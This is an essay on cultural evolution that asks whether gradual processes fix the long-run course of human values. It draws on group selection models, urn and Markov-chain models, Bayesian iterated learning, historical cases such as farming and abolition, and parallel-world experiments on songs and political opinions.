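Chance also matters while a norm is rare, however large the population. In the same model, a norm with a 10% advantage that starts with one person has a more than 80% chance of dying out. Many norms that would have done well once common must have vanished with their inventors. Selection can act only on the norms that survive, so the result may depend on luck.

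### Competition between groups

Besides acting on differences between individuals, selection can act on differences between whole groups, which is called cultural group selection. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, it requires only that groups differ in some cultural trait and that some versions of the trait spread between groups more than others. For example, if one gang of lobster fishers puts radios on its boats, other gangs can see the antennas and install radios too. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it will still spread if gangs without one tend to fail while gangs with one grow and split.

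Richerson and colleagues give the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the payment from a groom's family to the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribal systems, so they could send more men to fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many of the people they defeated. The Nuer's bridewealth customs spread because they happened to help the Nuer win wars.

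A difficulty for group selection is that a norm may be good for the group but costly to those who follow it. Brave warriors help to win the battle, while cowards share in the victory and are more likely to survive. The Price equation shows when such a norm can spread anyway. Let F be the fraction of all variation in the norm that lies between groups. Let b measure how much better groups do as more of their members hold the norm, and c how much worse a holder does than other members of the same group. Selection between groups pushes the norm up in proportion to bF, and selection within them pushes it down in proportion to c(1 − F). The norm spreads if

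b / c > (1 − F) / F.

If only 1% of the variation in a trait is between groups, group selection can spread the trait only when its benefit to the group is more than 99 times its harm to the individual. If the share is 10%, the benefit need only be more than 9 times the harm. Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data and found that the share of variation between neighbouring groups was about ten times larger for culture than for genes. Group selection is therefore much more plausible for values than for inherited temperament.

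Groups can also lower c, the individual's disadvantage from being brave, by punishing cowards. If the punishment is severe and easy to carry out, bravery stops being the worse choice. Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, including useless or cruel ones, so different groups can end up with different stable norms. Competition between groups then determines which norms become common, a process Smith (2020) calls equilibrium selection in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*.

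In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' accounts of violent conflict between clans in highland New Guinea to examine whether groups disappear often enough for selection between groups to matter. According to a summary by Richerson and colleagues, these conflicts fairly often destroyed a clan as a social unit, but most of its members survived and joined other groups. This would undermine genetic group selection, because the refugees brought their genes with them. Cultural selection could still work if the refugees or their children adopted their hosts' customs.

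Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used their estimates of group extinction rates to calculate that a trait that benefits groups could spread to most of a population of groups in 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations. By the odds equation, a trait needs an advantage of about 12% to 25% per generation to go from 10% to 90% of groups in that time. Groups with the trait would have this advantage if none of them disappeared, 10% to 20% of the groups without it disappeared each generation, and the survivors of both kinds filled the gaps in proportion to their numbers.

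The New Guinea evidence shows that clans died out quickly enough for selection to work on this timescale, but it provides little information about which customs helped clans survive. If defeat mostly came from bad luck or a poor position, useful customs would have spread more slowly. Conquest and absorption could plausibly change values over a thousand years, but they are much too slow to explain most of the changes people see in their own lifetimes, unless groups also imitate successful rivals.

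A norm that helps a group win may still make life worse. Among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, people shame and punish men who act like cowards in cattle raids, and the average raiding party has 315 men. Mathew and Boyd found that only 1% of male deaths came from violence among the Turkana, but about half came from raids between ethnic groups. The norms that keep peace within the group and supply it with warriors help it compete, but its men would probably live longer if no group in the region had norms that support raiding.

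### Are ideas and groups suitable units for selection?

Selection does not require ideas to copy themselves as genes do, and models in Boyd and Richerson's tradition allow people to blend what they learn, as *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* explains. The Price equation also works for a value that varies by degree. But blending weakens selection unless something maintains variety. If every learner adopted the average view of two people chosen at random, the variation would halve each generation, leaving only 3% for selection to act on after five generations.

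The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a more serious objection, which *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) summarises. People learn from many members of their community and from their own experience, so a belief may have no clear "parent", and no single person's version has much influence. He argues that without lines of descent, successful traits cannot pass consistently from one generation to the next.

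This objection works better for individual opinions than for the institutions of whole societies. Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs strongly followed language groups, as they would if peoples had inherited them from common ancestors. The customs matched those of neighbours, or of societies in similar environments, less closely. Even if a child learns about marriage from fifty people, a society's marriage rules can still pass down through generations if all fifty belong to that society. The findings are evidence of inheritance, not of selection, since harmless customs can pass down for centuries without helping anyone.

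Smith raises another difficulty, which is that people think about their norms. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt group norms unquestioningly and punish every deviation from them. People seem to evaluate, design and reshape norms for their own benefit where they can. These norms often help the group as well, because members do badly when their group does, especially in war. If he is right, many useful institutions exist because somebody wanted them, and competition between groups may have had little to do with it.

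Defenders of cultural selection reply that it can operate even when people think about what they are changing. Richerson and colleagues count guided invention among the forces of cultural evolution, and think it speeds up adaptation by supplying better variants than chance would. Defenders can also point out that nobody can redesign a whole culture from scratch. According to a chapter in *The Handbook of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015), no one alive, however clever, could recreate the world we live in. People change one part of a culture at a time, often without knowing what else depends on it, and others may or may not copy the change.

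I think both sides are partly right, but Smith's objection does change what we should expect.

If losing groups disappear, the values that help groups win contests spread. If people redesign norms to suit themselves, the values that spread depend on what people want and who has the power to change the norms. Even then, nobody may have chosen the overall result, because each reformer is pursuing a local aim.

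Selection between groups may also be weak. Cooperative groups often have cooperative neighbours, for instance because they share ancestors or copy each other. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, cooperative groups often face equally cooperative rivals and so gain less from cooperating than the simple models suggest. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this as a cancellation effect that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible.

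Chance also weakens selection between groups when few groups are competing. With 20 groups, luck will tend to swamp any group advantage below about 5% per generation, even if each group has a million members. Defenders of group selection can answer that groups also copy successful rivals, which is faster than waiting for unsuccessful groups to disappear. German dye firms dominated the world market by 1900 with the help of research laboratories, and British and American organisations later copied the laboratories. Such copying depends on outsiders being able to see what makes a group successful, and they can see a laboratory more easily than the habits of trust that may make it work.

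## When does a gradual process have an outcome fixed in advance?

Selection, copying and chance can all change values slowly, but we can't infer from the slowness whether the far future depends on where a society starts. Pollock (2008), in *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems*, compares two positions of a metal arm that turns on a pin. The arm always comes to rest in the same place if it hangs vertically, but stays wherever someone leaves it if it lies on a flat table. He asks whether technology, language and human history resemble the hanging arm or the flat one.

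History can matter in the short run and still make no difference in the long run. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) gives the settlement of the American West as a possible example. Where settlers went in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years. But even without a gold strike, people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually.

### Four kinds of gradual process

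| Kind of process | Where it leads | Do present values affect the far future? |
|---|---|---|
| One attractor | The same state, or mixture of states, from any start | No, they affect only the route |
| Several attractors | One of a few states, depending on the start | Yes, if a change takes the society across a boundary |
| Self-reinforcing early chance | Any of many stable states | Yes, and early changes matter most |
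| Unbounded random walk | Nowhere in particular | Yes on average, but chance increasingly hides the effect |

Page illustrates a process with one attractor using an urn that holds one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. If 60% of the balls are maroon, most draws will add brown ones, so the urn always moves back towards an even split. Adding a thousand maroon balls would delay this result but not change it. Values might behave the same way if every victory for one movement rallied its opponents.

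The model of conformity in the previous section has two attractors, because a norm with 60% support becomes nearly universal and one with 40% support almost disappears. Raising a norm's support from 40% to 45% has no lasting effect, while raising it from 45% to 55% changes the outcome. Even that change may not be permanent. Suppose that in each century there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a war or plague pushes the society across the boundary between the two, in either direction. The starting point would keep about 98% of its effect after 10,000 years, but only about half after 350,000. So whether a process has one long-run outcome or several can depend on how far ahead we look.

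Early luck matters most when each success makes further success more likely. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A small lead attracts users, whose adoption improves the technology and attracts more users. The economy can become locked in to a technology that is not the best available, could not have been predicted from supply and demand, and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* suggests Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example.

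The Polya urn is the simplest model of this kind. The rule is now to add a ball of the same colour as the one drawn. The share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level. If the urn holds one ball of each colour, an extra maroon ball raises the expected final share of maroon from 50% to 67%. If it holds fifty of each, the same extra ball raises it to only 50.5%. If a new religion's doctrines spread like this, one more supporter of a doctrine would matter far more among the first dozen members than a century later.

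A self-reinforcing process can still have an outcome fixed in advance. Page describes another urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown reinforces itself so much more strongly that its share always approaches 100%. So evidence that a value becomes more attractive as it spreads doesn't by itself show that a rival could have won.

In an unbounded random walk, a head start lasts on average, as in the earlier example, because nothing pulls values back. But if a society moves one step up or down each century, it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started after 100 centuries and 100 steps away after 10,000. Starting at +4 instead of +2 therefore raises the chance of being above zero by about 8 percentage points at the earlier date and 0.8 points at the later one. The expected benefit of the head start never fades if every step is equally valuable,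 but it fades slowly if all that matters is being above zero.

Many features of values can vary only within limits. A norm's support, for example, must stay between 0% and 100%. If support drifts at random and no new ideas appear, one norm eventually takes over for good, and each norm's chance of doing so equals its current share of support. Raising a norm's support from 30% to 40% would therefore raise its chance of taking over by ten percentage points. But if people keep reinventing norms that have died out, no norm takes over permanently, and the starting shares eventually stop affecting which norms people hold.

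### A society with two value systems

Page thinks that students of history neglect the Ergodic Theorem. It applies to a process with a finite number of states, in which the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and never changes. If the process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely that is, it has only one long-run distribution. Anyone who claims that history matters in the long run must therefore explain which condition fails.

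Suppose that a society always has one of two value systems, A or B. If it has A, there is a 0.10 chance that it leaves A in the next century. If it has B, there is a 0.05 chance that it returns to A. Each spell of A lasts ten centuries on average and each spell of B lasts twenty, so the society spends a third of its time in A in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, give the general formulas for a similar case with two languages:

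long-run share of A = return rate / (leaving rate + return rate) = 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3

factor by which the effect of the start shrinks = 1 − leaving rate − return rate = 0.85.

| Centuries from now | Chance of A if the society starts in A | Chance of A if it starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 19% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 30 | 34% | 33% |

After ten centuries, about 20% of the starting state's effect remains, and after thirty, less than 1%. Tarsney's model has the same kind of fading. The society never stops changing, and nobody can tell which system it will have in 10,000 years. The outcome is still predetermined, because the chance of A at that date is one third whatever the society's values are now.

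Suppose the society has B, and reformers can either convert it to A at once or permanently halve the rate at which it leaves A, from 0.10 to 0.05 per century. Conversion gains an expected 6.7 centuries of A over the whole future (1 / 0.15). Halving the leaving rate raises the long-run share of A from one third to one half, so it eventually gains a sixth of a century of A every century. It gains less at first because the society still has to reach A by itself, but its expected total gain passes that of conversion after about 5,700 years and reaches about 164 centuries after 100,000 years.

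In a process like this, changing how values evolve has a longer-lasting effect than changing today's values. The reformers might do better to work on schools, courts or the rules for amending a constitution than to win the current argument. But laws and schools change too. If the reform lapsed after ten centuries, the society would be about 6 percentage points more likely to have A than without the reform, and that gain would then shrink by 15% a century. A fuller model would include the laws in the society's state, and the long-run share of A would then depend on how often such laws are introduced and lapse.

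The theorem's conditions probably do not hold for a whole culture. Inventions and ideas keep creating new states and changing the chances of moving between old ones. Page also notes that a process with very many states may take so long to reach its long-run distribution that the prediction becomes meaningless. The theorem is more useful for narrower features of culture that depend on something stable, such as how people learn.

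### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish studied languages, but their mathematics also applies to customs. Their learners are Bayesian, so each starts with a prior (a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any evidence) and updates it by Bayes' rule. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior as measuring how much evidence a learner would need to adopt each hypothesis. It could reflect knowledge of other subjects or a limited memory, and need not be an inborn opinion.

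Suppose a fishing village has two possible customs, sharing the catch or keeping it. Learners give sharing a prior probability of 60%, and people follow their own custom 90% of the time. Each learner watches one person on one occasion. A learner who sees that person share becomes 93% confident that sharing is the custom, while a learner who sees the person keep the catch becomes 14% confident. The learner then adopts sharing with that probability and becomes the next learner's teacher.

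A sharer's pupil has a 0.148 chance of becoming a keeper, and a keeper's pupil has a 0.222 chance of becoming a sharer. These chances work like the leaving and return rates above, so the long-run share of sharers is 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.148), or 60%, which equals the prior. After ten learners, starting the chain with a sharer instead of a keeper changes the chance that the latest learner is a sharer by only about one percentage point. If learners watched three acts instead of one, the effect of the starting point would take about 42 learners to become that small, but the long-run share would still be 60%.

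Griffiths and Kalish prove that this is no coincidence. Let P(h) be the prior probability of custom h and P(d) the overall probability of seeing act d. If teachers' customs already match the prior, a learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h),

where the sum is over all possible acts. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and by the Ergodic Theorem no other distribution can do so. What the first teacher did is a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner in the chain.

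The proof depends on several assumptions:

- All learners have the same prior, and they learn and behave in the same way.
- Each learner has one teacher. (The result also holds in a very large population if everyone learns from one person chosen at random.)
- Learners know how often people act against their own custom.
- Learners adopt each custom with a probability equal to their confidence in it.
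- Every custom can eventually give way to every other.
- No custom gives its holders more pupils.

Psychologists tested the prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned how the length of one bar was related to the height of another, and the next student in the chain learned from that student's answers. The first student in each chain saw a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Earlier research suggested that people expect a rising line, and 28 of the 32 chains ended with one. Three others settled on a falling line, and one did not settle. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theory to chains of language models, puts the time to convergence at one to four generations. The result supports the theory for a simple task whose answer did not matter to the students. People may resist their own biases more when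 learning a religion or a moral code, which they rarely learn from one stranger.

### Where convergence to the prior fails

If learners always adopt the custom they think more likely, the starting point still stops mattering, but the prior no longer determines the result by itself. In the fishing village, learners would copy the one act they saw, and half of them would end up sharing. With a 95% prior for sharing, they would all share, whatever they saw. Griffiths and Kalish find that this way of choosing often exaggerates the learners' prior preference, and that the result also depends on how much each learner sees.

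Having several teachers makes a bigger difference. Kenny Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, modelled learners who gave one of two grammars a prior of 60% and heard three utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The favoured grammar ended with about 98% of the population if it started with more than about 45%; otherwise, the other grammar became dominant. These learners behave like conformists, because three utterances from a mixed population usually reflect the majority. When the two grammars started equally common, even a 51% prior was enough to bring the favoured one to about 98%.

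Most people learn their values from many others, so this model seems closer to moral learning than a chain does. The chain has one long-run distribution, but this model has two attractors, and present values can determine which one the population reaches. However, its learners assume that everything they hear comes from a single grammar. Smith suggests that the original result could hold again if learners realised that their teachers might disagree.

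The conditions of learning can also change over time. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that if each training session is slightly longer than the last, what the first teacher taught can survive indefinitely. Similarly, if the two-state society's chance of leaving A halves every century, it shrinks so quickly that a society starting in A has about an 81% chance of never leaving. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" works in the same way.

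Selection can overcome the prior as well. If sharers attracted many more pupils than keepers, sharing could remain common even among people who found it hard to learn. Griffiths and Kalish warn that unequal fitness could easily disrupt their result. Evidence from outside the chain matters too. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), each learner observes the world once and receives a limited message from the previous learner. The accuracy of their beliefs after 20 generations depends non-linearly on how much each learner can pass on. If experience provides evidence about which customs make people's lives better, chains of learners might converge on those customs instead of on their prior. The outcome could still be fixed in advance, but partly by facts about the world.

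### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues reached a similar idea by studying religion, social categories and folk beliefs about plants and animals. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* explains that they wanted to know why such beliefs have so much in common across cultures, and looked for the answer in features that all human minds share. They proposed that people rebuild much of what they learn, as in the earlier example of folktales. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that models based only on selection leave out this rebuilding.

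Iterated learning is a precise version of this process in which the learners' shared prior sets the direction of change. *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, allows for priors that are innate, cognitively attractive or acquired from culture. If people acquire the prior from culture, it might change while a chain of learners is converging on it.

*What are cultural attractors?* quotes Sperber's description of an attractor as "an abstract, statistical construct". On this view, an attractor is a pattern in the probabilities of change, not a cause of change. Unless we can explain the pattern, we can't tell whether it will last.

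Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich (2026), in *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, ran 18 chains of ten people. Participants read what percentage of two imaginary villages had traits such as friendliness or laziness, then marked the figures from memory on a line for the next person. The researchers expected the figures to move towards what people believe about the general population, but found no significant correlation with those beliefs. Most figures fell. Those that started at 50% or above tended towards 50%, and lower ones tended towards zero. Across the two villages this produced four clusters, and the starting figures predicted the final cluster 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

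The trend apparently had a trivial cause in how people used the line, since they also marked numbers below 50 too low in a separate test with no villages or traits. Someone who saw only the chains might have concluded that people gradually come to think less of everyone, and predicted that this would continue. A scale with more labels might have removed the trend. Ten generations are too few to show that all four clusters would have lasted.

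### Fixed, locked in and foreseeable

Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, lock-in requires uncertainty about the long run to fall. Suppose an observer knows the rates in the two-state society and gives a probability of one third to its having A in 10,000 years. If a revolution replaces B with A next century, her estimate stays at one third. Her uncertainty has not fallen, so there has been no lock-in, even though the long-run distribution was fixed all along. If a regime committed to A then found a way to stay in power forever, her estimate would rise to 100%, and that would be lock-in.

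The Polya urn is less clear-cut because uncertainty about the outcome shrinks without lock-in happening at any particular draw. An observer predicting the final share of maroon balls is typically off by about 29 percentage points at the start and 5 points once there are fifty balls of each colour.

People can also be uncertain about an outcome that is already fixed. Suppose historians think all societies will eventually value equality or all will eventually value hierarchy, and consider the two equally likely. They are very unsure about the far future, even though on either theory nobody's present values can affect it. Discovering which theory was true would remove their uncertainty without changing the society's prospects. To avoid counting that discovery as lock-in, we have to apply the definition to the uncertainty that would remain for someone who understood the process.

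An outcome can also be predictable and still depend on what people choose. A friend can be almost certain that a mother will feed her baby tonight, but the baby will eat only because she chooses to feed it. We might likewise confidently predict that a society will keep a value because we expect its members to go on defending it, and that prediction gives them no reason to stop.

It would be hard to tell from one society's history whether its values have a fixed long-run outcome. At the rates in the two-state example, five thousand years of written records would contain only three or four changes of value system, too few to estimate the rates or check whether they had stayed constant. Historians can find more cases by comparing societies that developed separately, and experimenters can run the same cultural process in several separate groups of participants.

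## Does history suggest that values follow necessity or accident?

People in the Americas and in Eurasia built cities and states without contact with each other, so their histories are something like separate runs of the same process. When separate runs end in similar ways, their starting points probably made little difference.

### Farming and the values of farmers

Farming is the best historical case for necessity. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen regions independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages after the climate steadied at the end of the last Ice Age. So many separate starts are hard to attribute to one inventor or one people's tastes.

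Assadi thinks that farming spread through competition for land, not because it improved health, and cites evidence that early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers. A field feeds more people than the same area of forest, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. If a valley could support either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers would have a five to one advantage even if one healthy forager were worth two farmers in a fight.

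Some families may have been glad to farm, especially when game was scarce. But people who disliked the results could not easily go back, because foraging could no longer feed everyone. Assadi considers competition a plausible reading of the evidence, and adds that most people, if asked, would probably not have chosen to end the foraging way of life.

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist, extends this reasoning to morals in his 2015 book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He argues that the way people capture energy limits how many can live together, and that population size limits which kinds of organisation work. Societies whose values suit a workable organisation do better than their rivals, so those values become common. By his estimates, foragers capture roughly 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel as well as food. Farming societies seldom get beyond 30,000, and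 Americans around the year 2000 used about 230,000.

Foragers move often and can store little, and most share food and resist anyone who tries to dominate the band. Large farming societies need people to dig canals, guard grain and collect taxes, and most of their members have thought it right for kings to rule subjects and husbands to rule wives. Fossil fuels made educated, mobile workers more productive than peasants bound to a lord. Morris thinks this is why people in industrial societies came to favour political equality and equality between the sexes, while tolerating large differences in wealth.

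The evidence for this theory is weakest for the industrial stage. Farming began about a dozen times, but fossil-fuel industry began only once, in Britain, and spread with British and later American power. Historians therefore have no separate case, such as coal-powered factories starting in China, for testing whether liberal values would still have followed. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had industrial economies and rejected liberal equality in different ways. Both eventually lost to coalitions that included liberal states, as Morris would expect, but the Soviet Union was on the winning side in the first of those contests. Two contests are too few to separate the effect of values from that of population, geography and alliances.

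The theory also predicts only broad attitudes. Classical Athens and imperial China both lived mainly by farming, yet Athenian citizens voted on their laws while the Chinese obeyed an emperor. How a people captures energy is even less useful for predicting whether they will eat pork, allow divorce or bury their dead. If Morris is right about the broad attitudes, they are fixed only while the source of energy stays the same, so the values of the far future would depend on which technologies people end up with.

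### One dimension of social complexity

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tested for regularities on a much larger scale in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each area, they listed the polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that held it at 100-year intervals, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE.

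This gave them 414 polities. Research assistants, guided by historians and archaeologists, coded 51 variables for each, and the team combined these into nine characteristics:

- population
- territory
- size of the largest settlement
- levels of hierarchy
- specialised government, such as judges and professional soldiers
- infrastructure
- writing and record-keeping
- kinds of text, such as history and fiction
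- money

They then used principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures as much as possible of the variation between cases. A single sum captured 77.2% of it. If every pair of characteristics had the same correlation r, the share would be

share of the first component = (1 + 8r) / 9,

so 77% corresponds to an r of about 0.74. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. Someone who knows that a polity had millions of people can therefore make a good guess that it also had officials, written records and coins.

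To check whether the pattern also held across regions, the team left out one region at a time, fitted their equations to the others and predicted the missing region's characteristics. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.72 for Africa and 0.70 for East Asia, but only 0.14 for Oceania and Australia and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The lowest scores tended to come from regions with few polities.

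Social complexity generally rose over time, with long flat stretches, sudden jumps and some severe collapses. Turchin and colleagues think it may ratchet upward because people can keep writing and coinage after an empire falls and use them to build the next one, as people in Italy did after Rome. They also think the upward trend fits the hypothesis that war between groups favoured large, complex societies, but they left testing it to later work.

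The team had no usable evidence for 3,700 of about 21,000 data points and filled them with many sets of plausible values. A letter objected to this method and proposed population density as a further dimension. In *Reply to Tosh et al.* (2018), Currie, Turchin and colleagues answer that their results held up under different assumptions about the missing data, and that density is hard to interpret because a small, simple society on a rich coast can be densely populated. A later study, *The two types of society*, largely replicated the findings with a different statistical method, but it used the same databank and so would share any errors in how the data were coded.

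The 77% figure is less surprising than it may seem, because three of the nine characteristics measure size. It also shows only which characteristics go together. Arm length and leg length correlate strongly among adults, but that doesn't mean everyone will grow to the same height. The evidence for a common direction comes from the upward trends in separate regions, and even there the timing differed enormously. For example, societies in the Americas were less complex than those in Eurasia when Europeans arrived.

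None of the nine characteristics is a value. A large state with judges and coins may burn heretics or tolerate them. Values are also harder to recover from the remains of past societies than roads or coins. When Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used the same databank in 2019 to date belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, 61% of the data points had no evidence on such beliefs, mostly those for smaller societies. They counted missing evidence as absence of belief, and their finding reversed when the missing data were handled in other standard ways. They later retracted the paper.

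### Was the abolition of slavery likely?

Most farming civilisations kept slaves, often for thousands of years, and no state legally permits it today. Historians disagree about whether abolition was bound to happen. Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industrial interests gained influence. Morris's theory suggests a broader version, in which machines and wage labour made forced labour unnecessary.

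MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition depended heavily on accident. He draws on *Moral Capital*, Christopher Leslie Brown's 2006 history of the early British abolitionist movement. Slavery was still very profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, the government promised slave owners £20 million, roughly 40% of its annual spending. Industrialisation doesn't rule out forced labour either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work.

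Brown asks why people acted against slavery when they did. Many Britons in the eighteenth century already thought slavery was cruel, but saw it as something distant that they could do nothing about. He argues that the American Revolution made slavery a politically useful issue. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade gave people a way to show that their nation was still virtuous. Small groups of Quakers and evangelical Anglicans were ready to organise a campaign. If the war had gone differently, that campaign might have come much later, and slaveholders in the American South would have remained in the empire as allies of those in the Caribbean.

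This history is strong evidence against the claim that owners gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. It does not refute the weaker claim that industrial growth moved political power towards people who owned no slaves. It is also better evidence about when slavery would be abolished than about whether it eventually would be. If each generation had a one in five chance of a successful abolition movement, the chance of ten generations passing without one would be only 11%, even though the success of any particular movement would look like an accident.

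That calculation assumes that abolition is permanent, but France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. If societies can abolish slavery and bring it back, how common it is in the long run depends on the rates of abolition and restoration, and nobody has good estimates of either.

Many countries abolished slavery, but they did not do so independently, so their number doesn't show whether abolition was inevitable. Britain used its navy, money and treaties to make other states give up the slave trade, and campaigners in different countries read one another's pamphlets. Farming, by contrast, began independently a dozen times. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether a world with modern industry but no British abolition movement would still have legal slavery.

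### How long do historical accidents last?

An accident matters less for the far future if its effects fade within a few generations. Economists have looked for effects that last much longer. In a 2011 study, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon matched survey answers from more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each respondent's ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. People from heavily raided groups reported less trust in relatives, neighbours and local government.

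Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that distrust was useful while the slave trade lasted, since neighbours and even relatives sometimes sold people into slavery, and that parents then taught it to their children. To check whether traders had taken more slaves from groups that were already distrustful, they used each group's historical distance from the coast, which affected how many of its people the traders took, and found the same pattern. In other parts of the world, distance from the coast did not predict trust in this way.

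The economic historian Morgan Kelly criticised this style of research in a 2019 paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places resemble one another in soil, language, wealth and much else, so a hundred districts provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If 200 districts were really 20 clusters of ten identical ones, an analyst who treated all 200 as independent would overstate the test statistic by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. A result that chance would produce about once in seven tries would then look like a one in 400,000 chance.

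Kelly replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen published studies with artificial noise that varied smoothly across geography. The noise often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. This means the studies often greatly overstated the statistical significance of their results, though it does not prove that the historical effects were absent.

Defenders of persistence research answer that many studies do more than correlate two maps. Some compare neighbouring places, and some trace the effect through the intervening centuries. For example, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and they checked this by comparing nearby towns. The hatred lasted nearly six centuries even though it brought the towns no obvious economic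 advantage. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders can wear down a local tradition.

Studies like these may also make persistence look more common than it is, because researchers have less reason to publish a paper about a medieval custom that left no trace. Even six centuries is short by longtermist standards. A difference that lasts 600 years on average, with a constant chance of ending each year, has about a 19% chance of surviving 1,000 years and practically none of surviving 10,000.

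### Rerunning culture in parallel groups

Unlike historians, experimenters can start the same culture more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters split the others at random into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

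Every song started with no downloads in every world, yet the eight charts differed from one another more than charts from people who chose independently, and the gap between hits and failures was also wider. If success depended only on what listeners liked, the eight charts should have been much the same. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made the information harder to ignore, and both effects grew.

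The songs' own appeal still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts gives the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another.

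Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design for political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments. In the first, 2,271 people gave their views on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and licences for jurors, on which people did not yet have strong opinions or party loyalties. In eight of the ten worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement.

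Without that information, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. With it, the average gap in agreement between Democrats and Republicans rose from about 10 percentage points to between 21 and 29, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. The direction of the gap was largely accidental, since on 13 of the 20 issues Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others. For example, Republicans backed a statement about students' character in four worlds while Democrats opposed it, and these positions were reversed in another world.

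The first ten people to answer had a large effect. Their party alignment on an issue correlated at 0.67 with that of everyone who followed in the same world, whereas the alignment among independent participants correlated at only 0.18 with the final result. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that each predicts, about 45% and 3%. Opinions on unrelated issues also became linked, but the links in one world explained on average only 3% of the variation in the links in another. Someone living in one of these worlds could easily have invented a deep reason for its links, such as one between disliking robot lawyers and valuing great books.

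Experiments do not always find that early luck wins. In some, groups start out favouring a worse option and later correct themselves. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer a condition that separates the two cases. Let d be the difference in the chance of choosing the better and the worse option when both are equally popular. Let M be the jump in the chance of choosing an option when it passes from just behind to just ahead. When the worse option is just ahead, the next person chooses it with probability

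½ − d/2 + M/2.

This is above one half exactly when M is greater than d. If d is 0.1 and M is 0.2, people choose the worse option 55% of the time once it has a narrow lead, so the lead can last. If d is 0.3, they choose it only 45% of the time, and a narrow lead tends to disappear. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that a worse option can stay ahead for good whenever M exceeds d. It could also stay ahead when M is smaller than d, if large majorities were persuasive enough. But in their reanalysis of three experiments with parallel worlds, including one on political preferences, groups generally corrected themselves in such cases.

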